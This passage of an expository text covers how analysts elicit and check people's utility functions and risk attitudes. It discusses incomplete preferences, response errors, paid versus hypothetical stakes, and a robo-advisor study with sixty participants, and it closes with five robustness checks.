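Alice makes Bob choose one of the two options every time, so she never observes indifference. Chambers and colleagues prove that this causes no lasting problem if Bob has a complete preference, because slightly different questions will reveal that preference. It is a bigger problem if he can't rank the options, because Alice records his forced choice as an inequality and can't tell it apart from one that reflects a real preference.

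In a 1992 experiment, Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir asked people to imagine a one-day sale. When the shop offered a Sony CD player at a bargain price of $99, 34% said they would wait and learn more before buying. When it also offered a better Aiwa player for $169, 46% said they would wait, but only 24% did when the second player was clearly worse than the Sony. The difficulty of the comparison seems to cause the delay. Eric Danan and Anthony Ziegelmeyer later ran a test with lotteries, in which participants could postpone a commitment at a small cost. Someone who knows what they prefer has no reason to pay to postpone. Danan and Ziegelmeyer concluded that preferences were significantly incomplete.

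A questionnaire should offer "equally good" and "I can't decide" as separate answers. If a respondent is unsure which applies, the analyst can improve one option slightly and ask again. Someone who finds 50 for certain exactly as good as an 80% chance of 100 should prefer 51 to that chance, while someone who can't compare the two will probably still be undecided.

If the respondent is comparing 50 for certain with an 80% chance of 100, "equally good" adds the equation b = 0.8, while "I can't decide" removes no functions. The analyst should still record the indecision, because it means that the set should keep at least one function with b above 0.8 and one with b below it. Suppose the respondent later prefers a 38% chance of 100 to 25 for certain. Then a is at most 0.38, and concavity makes b at most 0.76. All the remaining functions now favour the 80% chance over the 50, which contradicts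 the respondent's earlier indecision. Either the concavity assumption or one of the answers is wrong. After every new answer, the analyst can test for this with two linear programs, which check whether some remaining function favours each option.

If the respondent was undecided only because the question was confusing, the analyst should reword it or treat it as missing.

### Changing tastes and imaginary money

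An accurate set can go out of date. A client who answers a questionnaire at 30 may have children, debts or a pension by the time an investment service uses the answers. Chen and Liu, in their work on response error, distinguish mistakes from utility that depends on the person's circumstances. Both produce contradictory answers, but allowing for mistakes makes the set larger and keeps all the answers, whereas a real change in taste is a reason to discard the old ones.

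Timing can help distinguish mistakes from a change of taste. Suppose the respondent gives the same answer to a repeated question 80% of the time when their taste has not changed. If the analyst repeats three old questions after a year, the probability that all three answers differ through independent mistakes alone is only 0.008. If all three do differ, a change of taste is more plausible, especially if the new answers are all more cautious than the old ones. Just one different answer is little evidence either way.

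Imaginary stakes are another reason to doubt the answers, but the evidence is mixed. Hackethal, Kirchler and colleagues (2023) compared paid and unpaid versions of four standard risk tasks among private investors, professional investors and students, and found no significant differences in behaviour. This seems to conflict with the incentive effects that Berg and colleagues found. The results may differ because Berg and colleagues looked at whether choices agree with prices, whereas Hackethal and colleagues looked at how much risk people take within each task.

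Neither result shows how people behave with large sums. Experiments pay amounts that most participants can easily afford to lose, which isn't true of a retirement fund. If unpaid answers match those for small payments, the analyst doesn't need to pay respondents, but still has to assume that they would take the same attitude to risk with their savings.

### A robo-advisor with sixty users

Most tests of these methods use simulated respondents. Chen and Liu (2024), in *A Robo-Advisor System*, also questioned people. Their system selects pairs of lotteries using earlier users' ratings. It builds the set of increasing concave functions that fit a new user's answers and picks one function from the set in three ways. The pessimistic estimate gives a benchmark prospect the lowest expected utility, the optimistic estimate gives it the highest, and the neutral estimate lies midway between them. The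 system recommends the portfolio with the highest expected utility under the chosen function.

The simulated user had an exponential utility function on amounts from 0 to 500,000. All three estimates came closer to it as the number of random questions grew from 10 to 190. With 5, 10 or 20 questions, selected pairs gave better estimates than random pairs. For the neutral estimate, the average distance from the true function after 20 questions was 0.056 with selected pairs and 0.077 with random pairs.

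Chen and Liu also simulated investments in five exchange-traded funds from 2017 to 2023, starting with 10,000. The portfolios based on the three estimates performed much like the one based on the true function. This is weak evidence, because the simulated user's marginal utility falls by only about 1% for every extra 1,000. A portfolio's likely weekly gains and losses barely change that marginal utility, so the user cares about little except the average.

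A low-income student, an equipment operator and a well-paid professional with investment experience then answered eight questions about hypothetical prizes, which ranged from ¥800 in cash to a 0.1% chance of ¥1,000,000. The student's estimated function was the most risk averse. The professional always chose the higher average payoff, so his function was almost a straight line. Chen and Liu conclude that the estimates match the users' characteristics, but they had selected these three people because they were so different.

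Sixty more people answered the same eight questions. Chen and Liu summarized each estimate with an index equal to twice the area between the utility curve and the straight line from the lowest to the highest outcome, with both scales running from 0 to 1. The index is 0 for someone who cares only about the average and approaches 1 for someone who cares only about winning something. The table gives the average index values.

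| Group | Pessimistic | Neutral | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 women | 0.017 | 0.490 | 0.962 |
| 30 men | 0.010 | 0.412 | 0.814 |
| 27 people earning below ¥5,000 a month | 0.015 | 0.483 | 0.951 |
| 33 people earning above ¥5,000 a month | 0.013 | 0.425 | 0.837 |

Chen and Liu emphasize the differences between the groups. The difference between women and men is statistically significant at the 5% level for the neutral and optimistic estimates, but not for the pessimistic one. No difference by income or age is significant at that level.

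The differences between the columns are far larger. The same eight answers can make the average woman appear almost indifferent to risk or extremely averse to it, depending on which function the system picks. The neutral estimate's average is exactly halfway between the other two. Someone who skipped all eight questions would get about 0, 0.5 and 1, so the women's neutral average of 0.490 comes almost entirely from the method. The index also exaggerates the uncertainty in one respect, because nine tenths of its range is above ¥100,000, where a typical investor may not need to know much about utility.

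The tests with people only go as far as estimating their utility functions. Chen and Liu do not report any held-out questions or say whether participants would have accepted the portfolios. They assume the answers contain no mistakes, but acknowledge that people sometimes contradict themselves, which makes it hard to find a function that fits their answers.

### Five checks

The first check is to hold back some answers before building the set and then try to predict them. The held-back questions should resemble the real decision. An adaptive method should not choose them, because it tends to pick near ties, where even the true function predicts poorly. The analyst should also compare the predictions with those of a simple rule, such as always choosing the option with the higher average payoff.

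No function can predict a careless respondent perfectly. If each answer is correct with probability 0.89, the rate implied by 80% consistency on repeated questions, the true function predicts at least eight of ten held-out answers with probability 0.91. But a function that is right only 70% of the time does so with probability 0.38, so ten held-out answers from one person are a weak test. An analyst with many respondents can combine their results to test the class of functions, even if each person gives too few answers to test their individual estimate.

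Next, the analyst can repeat a few questions, beginning with those that affect the recommendation most. Even a good result may not hold later. Nitsch (2022) found that measures of how rational a person's choices are had low reliability across eight datasets with more than 1,600 participants in total. Repetition also misses errors that the respondent makes every time. In an interview that Lichtenstein and Slovic transcribed, a student had chosen the safe bet over the long shot all three times. His prices consistently contradicted that choice, as he had priced the safe bet at 400 points each time and the long shot at 500, 650 and 550.

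The analyst can detect this kind of conflict only by asking questions in a second format. They can ask the respondent to price one or two of the gambles already compared, and check whether each price falls in the range the remaining functions allow. Wu and Vieider (2025) analyzed 812 estimates from 166 papers and found that results vary systematically with the procedure, so the two formats are likely to disagree. If the formats disagree, the analyst can rely on the one most like the decision, or keep the functions that fit either one and check whether the recommendation stays the same.

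The fourth check is to remove each assumption and each answer in turn. In the running example, the decision is between S (50 for certain) and M (an even chance of 25 or 100).

| Removed | Largest regret of S | Largest regret of M | Maximin choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.05 | 0.25 | S |
| Concavity | 0.05 | 0.5 | S |
| The answer b ≥ 0.7 | 0.125 | 0.25 | M |
| The answer a ≤ 0.5 | 0.075 | 0.25 | S |

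The minimax regret choice is S every time. The maximin choice depends on the answer about 50, so an analyst who uses maximin should repeat that question first. Concavity greatly shrank the set but does not affect this decision.

One answer in Chen and Liu's questionnaire could have had a much larger effect. Suppose a participant chooses a 0.1% chance of ¥1,000,000 over ¥800 in cash. Under expected utility, the ¥800 then has a utility of at most 0.001. Because the utility function is concave, it can't rise faster above ¥800 than below it, so the index of risk aversion can't exceed 0.2, whatever the participant answers to the other seven questions. But many people who like an occasional lottery ticket are careful with their savings. If this participant treats a 0.1% chance as if it were 1%, the same answer allows an index of up to 0.92. Recalculating the index without that question would show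 how much the result depends on it.

Finally, the analyst can show the respondent the recommended option and its strongest rival as amounts of money and their chances, preferably without saying which one the method selected. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 of the participants in their third experiment and pressed them to resolve their reversals. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three more did so only after seeing how a trader could exploit them. The other two insisted that their original answers were right. People who give in to an insistent interviewer may be correcting a mistake or being polite.

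If the respondent in the running example rejects S and takes M, the analyst can add that choice to the other answers. This leaves the 11% of the triangle where M is at least as good as S, so the choice is consistent with all the earlier answers. But if the respondent rejects an option that every remaining function ranks strictly first, none of those functions describes the choice, and the analyst has to recheck the assumptions and the earlier answers.
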